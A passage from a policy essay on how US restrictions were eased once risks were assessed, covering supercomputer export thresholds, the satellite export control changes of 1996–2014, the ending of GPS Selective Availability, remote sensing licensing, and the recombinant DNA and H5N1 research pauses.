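The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that most scientific work needs. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion such operations a second. An exporter calculates adjusted peak performance by multiplying each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, then adding the results. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many scientific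 problems.

The first threshold was 0.75 WT. A computer with 100 ordinary processors, each capable of 10 billion operations a second, is rated at 0.3 WT, below the threshold, but would be rated at 0.9 WT if it used equally fast vector processors instead. The weighting therefore kept the control on specialized scientific machines while releasing many that companies had assembled from mass-market chips.

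After the change, in June 2006, GAO again found that the President's justification for the threshold did not fully meet the 1998 law's requirements, according to the report's title in the LegiStorm database. Wassenaar's members have since raised the limit several times, including to 29 WT under changes agreed in December 2017 and later to 70 WT. A buyer can still link computers that each fall below the limit. The newer performance limits on AI chips reduce this weakness by rating the chip instead of the finished machine.

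## Communications satellites: released, restricted again and released after a risk study

While officials were repeatedly raising the speed above which computer exports were restricted, Congress took away their power to decide how satellite exports were controlled. A communications satellite relays television, telephone calls and data, usually from an orbit about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. The United States had moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list by the end of 1996, but returned them to the Munitions List from March 1999 until November 2014.

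In the 1990s, China's Long March rockets were a cheap way to launch satellites. An American company that sent a satellite to China for launch was exporting it, even if no Chinese customer would ever use it, so the company needed a license. The State Department handled all these licenses until 1992, when President George H. W. Bush's administration moved some commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list. President Clinton moved the rest in 1996.

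### Two accidents and the reviews that followed

In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded soon after liftoff, destroying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another Long March crashed near its launch site, carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral. The customers and their insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong before they risked another launch, and engineers from the American companies helped investigate.

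A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox later investigated both episodes. It found that Hughes had alerted the Chinese to weaknesses in the rocket's fairing, the nose cone that protects the satellite, and in their calculations of the stresses of flight. After the second crash, Chinese engineers blamed one part of the guidance unit. A review team led by a Loral executive doubted this and suggested checking other parts, and the Chinese then traced the fault to one of those. The team had sent its report to China without a State Department license.

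The committee concluded that this advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could also help China's missiles. It is hard to establish how much it helped the missiles. Most missiles gain little from a stronger fairing, but an engineer who has learned to diagnose a guidance fault can use that skill on any rocket. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million. Neither case went to trial, so no court tested the committee's technical conclusions.

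The Chinese learned little from the satellites themselves. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a study that Congress ordered years later, describes what a satellite maker and a launch company normally exchange. The satellite maker supplies its satellite's weight, size, electrical needs and tolerance for heat and vibration. The launch company supplies matching data about the rocket, and both sets of data go into one contract document. The satellite maker does not help to configure the rocket, plan its flight or load its fuel.

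After a failure, the engineers have to explain why the rocket broke, and they can hardly do that without teaching its builders something. The departments judged that advice of this kind helps a country more than taking apart a satellite it physically holds. They found that the violations had occurred in failure reviews, after the launches, and not while companies were preparing satellites for flight. (They date the violations from 1996, although Hughes had carried out its review the year before.)

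The companies broke an existing rule that required a State Department license for advising on a foreign rocket, even when Commerce had licensed the satellite. But the 1996 transfer had also removed a safeguard, because Defense Department monitors did not attend launches that Commerce had licensed. The departments concluded that the violations had happened "in large part" because the monitors were absent.

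### The law that put every satellite back

In October 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its work, Congress returned all satellites and related items to the Munitions List through the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999. The act also removed the President's power to take them off the list. After that, space items were the only dual-use products that American law required the government to treat as weapons.

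The Munitions List already covered almost any part that a company had modified for a listed item. Once satellites were back on the list, a solar panel sized for a television satellite, or a hinge adapted to unfold its antenna, needed much the same license as a military imaging satellite.

The act also required the Defense Department to monitor every foreign launch of an American satellite, unless the launching country belonged to NATO or to a group of other close allies. Monitors sat in on technical meetings and reviewed documents before companies sent them abroad, and the companies paid for the monitoring. Two rockets still launched from China, in December 1998 and June 1999, carrying four American satellites that Commerce had approved earlier. Launching from China also required a presidential waiver of the sanctions that Congress had imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.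 By 2012 no President had granted a waiver for a satellite licensed under the new law.

The monitoring seems to have worked. The departments reported no known unauthorized transfers in more than 100 monitored launches over ten years. Some may have gone undetected, since monitors can't report conversations held elsewhere, but the record compares well with the two serious cases among the far fewer launches from China before 1999.

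However, the law required monitoring by country, regardless of risk. In Russia, an American company had to pay for guards to watch a custom-built table that had held a satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. The law did not require monitors when American and Russian engineers discussed modifying a Russian engine for a new American rocket, although these talks were far more sensitive. The Defense Department could choose to monitor them, but only at its own expense.

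### The section 1248 study

Section 1248 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2010, passed in October 2009, required the Secretaries of Defense and State to assess the national security risks of removing satellites and their components from the Munitions List, and to recommend which items to remove and what safeguards would be needed. An interim report in May 2011 found that the risk of moving communications satellites off the list was manageable, according to Space Daily's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011). The final report followed in April 2012. The study cost the Defense Department about $876,000.

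Commerce, NASA and the intelligence agencies also took part. *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls* quotes Gregory Schulte, a Defense Department official, as saying the reviewers had looked "item by item, technology by technology." They first asked whether an item was specially designed for military or intelligence work and whether its buyers were mainly governments. Then they considered who else made it and what advantage it gave. An item was a candidate for the Munitions List if, for example, it came almost exclusively from the United States and gave a critical military or intelligence advantage. Finally, they turned these judgments into measurable limits, such as antenna size, so an exporter could tell which list applied without knowing why an engineer had designed the part.

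This method asked a question that the foreign availability test leaves out, namely how much military advantage an item provides. The reviewers sorted the items as follows:

| Safe to move to the Commerce list | To stay on the Munitions List |
|---|---|
| Communications satellites without classified components | Satellites with a purely military or intelligence mission |
| Less capable imaging satellites | More capable imaging satellites |
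| Parts for these satellites, below set performance limits | Parts found only in the satellites above |
| | Help with foreign launches and failure reviews, for any satellite |

The departments warned that a country with little experience in space could use the items in the left-hand column to build basic military communications, take reconnaissance pictures or jam other satellites. Without suitable controls, releasing the items could significantly improve that country's military potential. The departments considered the risk acceptable only because Commerce would still require licenses and could refuse them for hostile countries.

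The study has the limits expected when a government reviews its own policy. The administration had approved the method in August 2010 for rewriting the whole Munitions List, and it already wanted to move less sensitive items to Commerce. The published report ranks risks in words and never estimates how likely a diversion was or how much harm it would do. Defense's endorsement of the release still carries some weight, because the Pentagon had often resisted earlier releases.

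The study's evidence on China is mixed. The departments reported that China had recently tried to buy a complete set of European imaging satellites, but American law had blocked the sale because the satellites contained American technology. The strict control had clearly worked in this case, and the departments proposed to keep that technology on the Munitions List. But China had made 15 space launches in 2010, one more than the United States, after more than a decade without legal access to American satellites. The departments saw this progress as a reason for caution because they expected China to advance faster if it could buy more. A critic could equally cite it as evidence that the ban had achieved little.

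### Did the control cost American companies their market?

Satellite makers blamed the 1998 law for their losses. Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012), an article for lawyers, stated that strict controls had "drastically eroded" American manufacturers' share of the world market since 1999. Companies also reported that export controls had made them less competitive when they answered a Commerce Department survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment*, and many of them did not understand the rules.

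The control could drive buyers away. The United States was the only country that treated all commercial satellites as munitions, and the only one that controlled the resale of foreign satellites containing its parts. Some manufacturers avoided these controls by designing satellites with no American parts, called "ITAR-free" after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for munitions. This hurt small American suppliers most, because foreign satellite makers could replace their parts fairly easily.

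The government rarely refused to license satellite parts for friendly countries. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licenses for parts going to 36 of these countries and approved 95.7% of them without extra conditions. The government denied or returned only 0.3%, or about six. Buyers in these countries could expect approval, but they had to wait for it and then ask again before reselling the parts. A buyer choosing between two similar parts might well take the one without this paperwork.

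It is much less clear that the control caused most of the loss. The Departments of Defense and State reported that other countries had become more proficient in space technology over the previous 15 years, so American companies would have lost some sales anyway. Orders for commercial satellites also fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000. And the survey answers came from companies that stood to gain from looser rules.

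One official estimate suggests a small effect. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014), the rule that eventually released the satellites, did not expect the change to alter exports by $100 million or more, which is less than the price of many single communications satellites. This figure does not settle the dispute, because it appears in a routine legal checklist without any calculation, and sales lost over 15 years might not return at once. The control probably caused some of the business losses among American suppliers, particularly in parts, and European competition would probably have caused much of the rest anyway.

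### The second release and its conditions

The departments needed Congress to permit any release they recommended. In May 2012 the House passed a defense bill with the necessary provision. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported that people who remembered earlier failures doubted the provision would become law. It became section 1261 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013. The State and Commerce Departments proposed new rules in May 2013 and published them a year later, on May 13, 2014.

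Most of the changes took effect on November 10, 2014, after exporters had six months to reclassify their products. The changes for certain microchips built to withstand radiation took effect earlier, on June 27. Their makers had warned that the next generation of ordinary commercial chips might exceed the old limits, which would have forced the companies to register with the State Department as arms makers.

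The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) set out these main conditions:

- **Licenses.** Satellites and most of their parts still needed a license for every country except Canada. Exporters could send most of them to 36 allies and partners under the Strategic Trade Authorization, but not the most sensitive software and technology.
- **China and other barred countries.** Officials would refuse all licenses for China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, and would normally refuse them for other countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo.
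- **Foreign satellites with American parts.** Foreign companies could resell satellites under the Commerce list's usual 25% rule for American content, except to countries under an arms embargo, where the limit was zero.
- **Launches abroad.** An exporter seeking a license for a foreign launch had to show plans for protecting technology and encryption, approved by the Defense Department and the National Security Agency or still under discussion with them. It also had to show that it had arranged for monitors. For launches in allied countries, the Defense Department could waive these requirements.
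- **Technical help.** Americans still needed a State Department license to help foreigners attach a satellite to a rocket or investigate a failed launch, whoever had built or owned the satellite.

Under the zero limit, a European company needed an American license, which officials would refuse, to sell China a satellite containing even one American connector made specially for satellites. It also could not have that satellite launched in China for a customer in Brazil, because the bureau counted both the country of launch and the country that would control the satellite in orbit. The Tiananmen sanctions alone would not have prevented such sales. They barred the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets and the export of munitions to China, but the munitions ban no longer covered satellite parts once they left the Munitions List.

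The last condition kept control of the advice that had caused the trouble in the 1990s. As in 1996, Commerce licensed the satellite and State licensed the advice, but this time monitors remained in place.

Several companies asked for further relaxation, and two of them argued that purely commercial items should face lighter controls. The bureau replied that any satellite has a global reach because of its position and could carry a different payload. State Department officials gave a similar answer to someone who wanted amateur radio satellites taken off the Munitions List, writing that where possible they controlled items by capability, not intended use. This rule is reasonable for hardware that outlasts its first owner's plans, but it left some commercial products, including spacecraft for carrying passengers, under the same rules as weapons.

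The release has lasted. After reading further comments, the Department of State revised the list again in January 2017, in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, but did not put commercial communications satellites back on it.

### Fifteen years and eight months

The 1998 law took effect on March 15, 1999. The times below are rounded to the nearest month.

| Step | Date | Time since March 15, 1999 |
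|---|---|---|
| Congress orders the risk study | October 28, 2009 | 10 years 7 months |
| Final report | April 2012 | 13 years 1 month |
| Congress lets the President decide again | January 2, 2013 | 13 years 10 months |
| Proposed rules | May 24, 2013 | 14 years 2 months |
| Final rules | May 13, 2014 | 15 years 2 months |
| General release | November 10, 2014 | 15 years 8 months |

The study took about two and a half years. Implementing the release under the new law took another 22 months. Technical uncertainty about communications satellites did not cause this delay, since the departments had already published draft rules with their report.

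An agency can change a regulation under the authority Congress has already given it. It drafts the new text, consults other departments, sometimes notifies Congress and publishes the result. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list in 1996, the new rule came out 45 days after his order. But neither an agency nor the President can repeal a statute. The 1998 law required satellites to be on the Munitions List, so Defense and State could not move them, whatever they found, until a new law was enacted.

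For fast computers, Congress had required only a report and a waiting period, and left the decision to the President. The satellite law blocked releases however well they were argued, including the kind of loosely argued release that GAO had criticized for computers. It also gave officials no way to release even a minor part, such as a hinge, while keeping control of the rest.

The statute may not explain the whole delay, because a President with full authority to remove satellites from the Munitions List might also have kept them there for years after the Loral and Hughes cases. Its effect is clearest after August 2009, when President Obama ordered a review of all export controls. His administration could start rewriting the rest of the list by regulation, but had to wait until 2013 for permission to change the satellite entry.

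The 2013 law returned most of the decision to the President. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, however, it required officials to refuse licenses for China and allowed no American content in satellites resold there. When one company complained that commercial satellite parts would face a stricter written policy for China than some military items on the Commerce list, the bureau answered that the statute required this. A later administration can therefore ease the rules for most countries by regulation, or return communications satellites to the Munitions List, but it would need Congress to repeal the bar on China.

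## GPS accuracy and satellite images: release once a narrower safeguard existed

Officials could not release communications satellites until Congress changed the law, but President Clinton could give civilians a more accurate GPS signal without Congress, because the Defense Department ran the Global Positioning System and could change the signal by sending commands to the satellites. His administration still waited until the military had another way to stop an enemy from using the more accurate signal. The government later gave up most of its standing limits on commercial satellite images too, but kept the power to interrupt imaging.

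### The error in the civilian signal

A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. In the 1990s the satellites sent an encrypted signal for the armed forces and an open one for everyone else. From March 25, 1990, the Defense Department deliberately made the open signal less accurate, using a feature called Selective Availability. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing document from 2000, explains that the feature altered the satellites' clock signals and the orbital data they broadcast, in a coded way that authorized receivers could undo. Radio waves travel about 30 meters in 100 billionths of a second, so shifting a clock by that much makes a satellite seem about 30 meters nearer or farther than it is. The error kept changing, so users could not quickly remove it by averaging their readings.

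With the error on, a civilian receiver's horizontal position was within about 100 meters of the truth 95% of the time. With it off, officials expected an accuracy of 10 to 20 meters. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives measurements from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, where 95% of readings fell within 45.0 meters on the last full day of the error and within 6.3 meters two days later. The area in which the receiver might be had shrunk by a factor of about 50. (The station's equipment also corrected for delays in the upper atmosphere, which ordinary receivers could not do, so most users gained less.)

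The feature also caused trouble for American forces. In September 1990, before the Gulf War, the Defense Department set the error to zero because it had too few military receivers, and did not restore it until July 1991.

### Correcting the error from the ground

Civilians soon got around Selective Availability with differential GPS. A ground station at a precisely surveyed point compares its known position with what the satellites indicate. If the signal makes a satellite seem 40 meters too far away, the station broadcasts that figure and nearby receivers subtract it. This removes deliberate errors as well as natural ones.

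According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), commercial services already offered accuracies of close to one meter in most populated parts of the world. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were planning and paying for their own networks to remove the error that another part of the government was adding. Russia's rival system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error.

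Defense officials argued that the feature was still useful. They thought an enemy was much more likely to use the open signal, which took little skill, than to set up differential corrections. If an enemy did use correction stations, American forces could jam or destroy them.

The Research Council's committee replied that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also install a correction station, which took less than an hour. The station would be hard to find if it broadcast at low power or in short bursts. An error of 100 meters also did not protect a city from an attacker who wanted to cause terror. The committee acknowledged that accuracy of 30 meters would help an enemy hit small, valuable targets, but it thought both levels of accuracy were dangerous enough to justify jamming the signal in wartime. Jamming could also block the differential corrections, which Selective Availability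 could not do.

Jamming the open signal would also have hampered American troops, because their receivers first locked on to that signal and used it to find the encrypted one. The National Research Council found that countermeasures against enemy use of GPS were inadequate at the time and urged the military to buy receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly. It expected that American forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years.

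The committee did not want civilians to wait for this, so its report, published by the National Academies, recommended setting the error to zero immediately and disabling the feature after three years, with the power to restore the error until then. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND study for the White House, was more cautious. It advised the Defense Department to make sure it could deny GPS selectively to an enemy, and advised against broadcasting accuracy corrections over wide areas until countermeasures or agreements could deal with misuse.

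### The 1996 directive

Clinton chose the slower course in his directive of March 1996. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) announced an "intention to discontinue" Selective Availability within a decade, while giving the armed forces enough time and resources to prepare fully. Each year from 2000, the President would decide whether to keep Selective Availability. Before each decision, the Defense Secretary would consult the Transportation Department, the head of the CIA and other agencies, then assess whether it was still needed and make a recommendation.

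The directive also required the Defense Department to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS "without unduly disrupting or degrading civilian uses." It did not specify a method, and the department chose regional denial, blocking the signal in a conflict area while leaving it available elsewhere. Selective Availability could not do this because it degraded the signal worldwide.

### Fourteen months of study and a secret test

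Arthur Money, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, described the decision at the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on May 1. In December 1998 he had asked the military's joint staff to plan for ending the error. Working groups from the four services and the main intelligence agencies spent 14 months on the question, and the joint staff reported on February 17, 2000, that the error could be set to zero. An interagency board considered the recommendation in March. Clinton approved it on April 28, and the error disappeared just after midnight, Washington time, on the night of May 1. The release came a little over four years after the directive, which had allowed ten.

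Money said several times that the government would not turn off the error until it could deny the signal to an adversary, and that nothing else was delaying the decision. The military had been testing its method for years, and the test that convinced officials came shortly before the February report. Money said that blocking GPS in the Balkans, for example, would cause no problem for someone in Berlin or Athens.

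The other main evidence was a threat assessment. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited assessments that ending the error would have "minimal impact on national security." Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) give a little more detail. White House staff wrote that the decision was "not risk-free," but that enemy systems using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected. Defense Secretary William Cohen concluded that the economic and international benefits of a better civilian signal far outweighed the error's minimal military value.

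Outsiders cannot check much of this. Money refused to explain how regional denial worked or how large an area it could cover, and censors removed nearly all of Cohen's memo before its release. The threat finding is also ambiguous. Enemies might not have built GPS-guided weapons because they lacked the ability or the interest, or because Selective Availability had discouraged them. The last explanation seems least likely, since differential corrections were cheap and widely available, but the published documents do not rule it out.

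If the Research Council was right that the error gave little protection, waiting five years for a tested substitute deprived civilians of substantial benefits for little military gain. The best argument for waiting is that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies eventually supported the release, which they might not have done in 1995.

### Galileo and the timing

The government also had a commercial motive. The European Union was deciding whether to build its own navigation system, Galileo. In the secret memo of April 28, Clinton's advisers told him, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days later James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told reporters that foreign systems were "not really a driver" of the decision.

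Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reported that many observers had expected the release in 2003 or 2004, and that the early date prompted speculation about Galileo, an upcoming conference on radio frequencies and Vice President Gore's election campaign. Money denied that the conference was a motive. The successful test probably made the release possible, and competition from Europe, which built Galileo despite the release, probably gave officials a reason not to delay it.

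### From switched off to removed

Clinton ordered the Defense Department to do nothing that would prevent it from restoring the error later. His advisers explained that removing the feature from the satellites would be expensive and that it might be useful against an unexpected threat. According to Aviation Today, industry groups objected because aviation equipment makers would still have to include software to correct for the error in case it returned, but would have no live signal to test the software on.

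The attacks of September 11, 2001 were the first serious test of the policy. Six days later, the board that managed GPS announced that it had not used Selective Availability since the release and still did not intend to. It gave a similar assurance in March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, according to the government's own account, *Selective Availability*.

In March 2007 a new federal advisory board urged the Defense Department never to degrade the signal again. Its chairman, former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, said he could not conceive of any situation in which the feature would be credible, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). That September the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. Officials thus gave up the option of reversing the release, which they had not used in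 more than seven years that included a major terrorist attack and two wars.

### Limits on satellite images

An American company needs a license from NOAA, part of the Commerce Department, to operate a satellite that photographs the Earth. For years these licenses limited how sharp an image the company could sell. Resolution is usually given as the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

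In June 2014 the satellite operator DigitalGlobe announced that the Commerce Department would let it sell black-and-white images with a resolution of 25 centimeters, instead of 50, starting six months after its next satellite entered service. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide covers about 32 pixels at the old limit and about 130 at the new one. Officials kept the control and changed its threshold, as they had done for computers.

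A rule that NOAA published on May 20, 2020, went much further. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*, it removed most limits on how companies operate their satellites, including limits on resolution. It also barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a license. NOAA had planned to sort satellites into "low risk" and "high risk" groups, but as The Space Review reported, the final rule sorted them by who else could supply the same data.

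| Tier | Who else can supply substantially the same data | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources that NOAA does not license, such as foreign companies | Few conditions |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | More conditions, including "shutter control" |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus possible temporary ones written for the particular system |

Shutter control is the government's power to order a company to stop taking or distributing certain images for a time. It resembles regional denial because officials can limit the restriction to the time and place of a threat.

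If an American company develops a kind of radar image that nobody else sells, its system belongs in Tier 3. A second American company's application to sell the same images belongs in Tier 2. If a European company were already selling them, both applications would belong in Tier 1. Tier 1 uses the same reasoning as the foreign availability test, but officials apply it to every application, and a company need not file a separate claim. The rule also cut the review time for applications from 120 days to 60, according to SpaceNews.

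### Temporary conditions and their expiry

Many of the older restrictions were known only to the government and the companies that had to obey them. NOAA first proposed to write several of them into its regulations. Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA’s Changes to its Remote Sensing Requirements* (2020), an article on a space law blog, explains that companies objected because regulations rarely change, so the restrictions would have stayed in place while foreign competitors improved. NOAA agreed, and generally kept only the restrictions required by statute as permanent conditions.

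The temporary conditions in Tier 3 were supposed to last no more than three years. In 2023 NOAA lifted most of them, and its administrator, Rick Spinrad, said the agency had kept its promise to industry. But NOAA kept a small number at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must re-validate them every year until they end, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. This replaced the three-year limit on those conditions with a yearly decision that has no final date. The 2020 rule was still in the federal regulations in August 2026, according to the government's online edition, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

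### A promise to release and a restriction that expires

The GPS directive and the imaging rule both used dates, but they differed in what happened if officials did nothing. Under the directive, Selective Availability would continue until the President ended it. The ten-year target for ending it was only an intention, with no legal force. Under the imaging rule, a temporary condition expires unless the Secretary of Defense acts to keep it.

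The military objection to promising a release date is that forces may not be ready by then. The directive addressed this by tying the release to their preparations, which also gave the Defense Department a great deal of influence over the timing. Annual reviews alone might have led to a recommendation to wait every year. They worked for GPS partly because the department had a definite task, to build and test a substitute, and could say when it had finished.

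An expiring restriction is open to a different objection, that the danger may outlast it. A picture of a military base can be as useful to an enemy in the fourth year as in the first. To address this, the rule lets the Secretary renew a condition that still matters and keeps shutter control available for emergencies. Meanwhile, a limit on American companies protects less once foreign companies sell the same pictures.

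Congress's sunsets on export controls released very little, because presidents kept the controls in force under other laws. The imaging rule blocked one similar way of extending restrictions by barring new conditions on existing licenses, which may help explain why most of the temporary conditions ended. The remaining ones can still last indefinitely, because the Secretary can re-validate them each year.

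Mistakes are also easier to correct with GPS than with images. When the government ended the deliberate GPS error in May 2000, monitoring stations around the world recorded the change within a minute or two. The government could have restored the error for every receiver until the new satellites arrived. With images, it can use shutter control to stop a company from taking or selling more, but it cannot recall those that customers already have.

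## Genetic engineering and dangerous viruses: research resumed after risk assessment

The restrictions in these cases applied to experiments rather than exports, because scientists cannot take back a method that others have read about, and some experiments involve microbes that can multiply if they escape. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own genetic engineering in 1974 and resumed it under safety rules, which the U.S. government relaxed in stages until 1982. Flu researchers paused work on a bird flu virus in 2012. The government suspended funding for similar research from 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025.

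### The 1974 moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. It lets bacteria make useful substances such as human insulin, but in the early 1970s nobody knew whether it could also make harmless bacteria dangerous.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that another biologist telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli*, the bacterium he planned to use, lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy asked Berg for advice, and his small group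 met for one day in April 1974 and published its recommendations in July.

The group asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. No law backed the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed," though universal compliance with a voluntary pause is hard to verify.

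About 150 scientists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes the two principles behind those rules: scientists should plan containment as part of an experiment's design, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg chose the participants for their scientific expertise, so the people who judged the risks were largely those who wanted to do the work. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

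### Graded containment and its relaxation

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited a few kinds of experiment and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment, which covered the laboratory's equipment and working practices. They often also required biological containment, the use of weakened organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the rules at first bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced at least 12 bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed. The NIH could therefore relax its rules without waiting for Congress,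 whereas the Defense and State Departments later had to wait for Congress before relaxing the rules on satellites.

The guidelines had two flaws that slowed their relaxation. They contained no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters observes in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy. Fredrickson writes that the limits agreed at Asilomar also made the real risks harder to measure by severely restricting the experiments that might have revealed them.

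A revision in December 1978 fixed the first problem. Anyone could now propose a change, which had to appear in the Federal Register at least 30 days before the NIH's advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH director then made the final decision. The committee also gained 14 members, six of them non-biologists.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's group asks scientists to defer certain experiments |
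| February 1975 | The Asilomar meeting replaces the moratorium with containment rules |
| June 1976 | The NIH issues its guidelines |
| December 1978 | The NIH loosens the guidelines and adds a procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | Containment falls for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | The NIH lowers containment again and reduces reporting |
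| July 1981 | The NIH exempts work with K-12 and a few other organisms |
| April 1982 | The NIH keeps the guidelines mandatory for institutions it funds, with prior review for certain experiments |

### The polyoma experiments

A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the best-known test of the risk. They put genetic material from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into weakened K-12 bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. Mice are so sensitive to polyoma that even a small amount of infection should have been detectable.

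Results published in *Science* in March 1979 showed that the live bacteria carrying the viral genes did not infect the mice. When the researchers injected the combined DNA without the bacteria, some preparations did cause infection, but much less readily than the virus itself. Supporters of looser rules concluded that putting a virus's genes into K-12 made them less dangerous.

Critics thought the experiments proved much less. In *Nature* that December, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the results showed the work was safe. One member of the NIH's committee cited their article when he urged Fredrickson not to exempt K-12. He also cited other experiments in which weakened bacteria had survived in people better than expected, and noted that nobody had tested whether they could pass genes to the most common bacteria in the human gut.

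The historian Susan Wright also criticized the choice of test. Grist, an environmental magazine, reported her charge that the planners wanted an experiment that would reassure the public. She quoted a transcript in which one participant admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise. According to Wright, the weakened bacteria caused tumors in some animals, and the disturbing results never reached a major journal. *Science* published the main mouse results, so her claim about publication cannot apply to them. The transcript is better evidence for her case because it suggests that politics influenced which risks the planners tested.

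The experiment was a good test of whether common laboratory bacteria could become an effective way to spread a virus, but it could not establish the safety of every gene in every organism. Experience added some evidence. By 1978 American researchers had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA, and some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium now thought the risks much smaller. But that number of studies was too small to rule out rare disasters. If none of 250 similar studies had caused harm, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1.2% per study. It therefore also mattered that K-12 was known to survive poorly and to be poor at causing disease.

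The committee voted to exempt most K-12 work in September 1979. In January 1980, Fredrickson lowered the containment requirements but still required researchers to notify a local safety committee. The full exemption followed 18 months later. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped call for the moratorium, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

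Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH's guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thinks the caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. Nobody has reimposed the moratorium. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) is open until October 19.

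### The bird flu pause, 2012–2013

The next dispute concerned experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about half the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* explains that the work revealed a possible pandemic threat but also raised the question of whether the experiments had increased it.

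In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the U.S. government, recommended leaving important details out of both papers. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing them, though its members were divided over Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in research on how H5N1 might spread between mammals. The pause lasted a year. When they ended it in January 2013, they said it had given governments and health bodies time to review their rules, and that work should resume only where those rules were settled. American-funded researchers had to wait for a new review process, which the Department of Health and Human Services published that February. The pause produced new rules and much public discussion, but no experiment comparable to the polyoma test.

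### The funding pause, 2014–2017

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories reported several accidents. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have been exposed to live anthrax, and one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Officials also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. These accidents weakened the argument that the best laboratories could be trusted to avoid mistakes, although none involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

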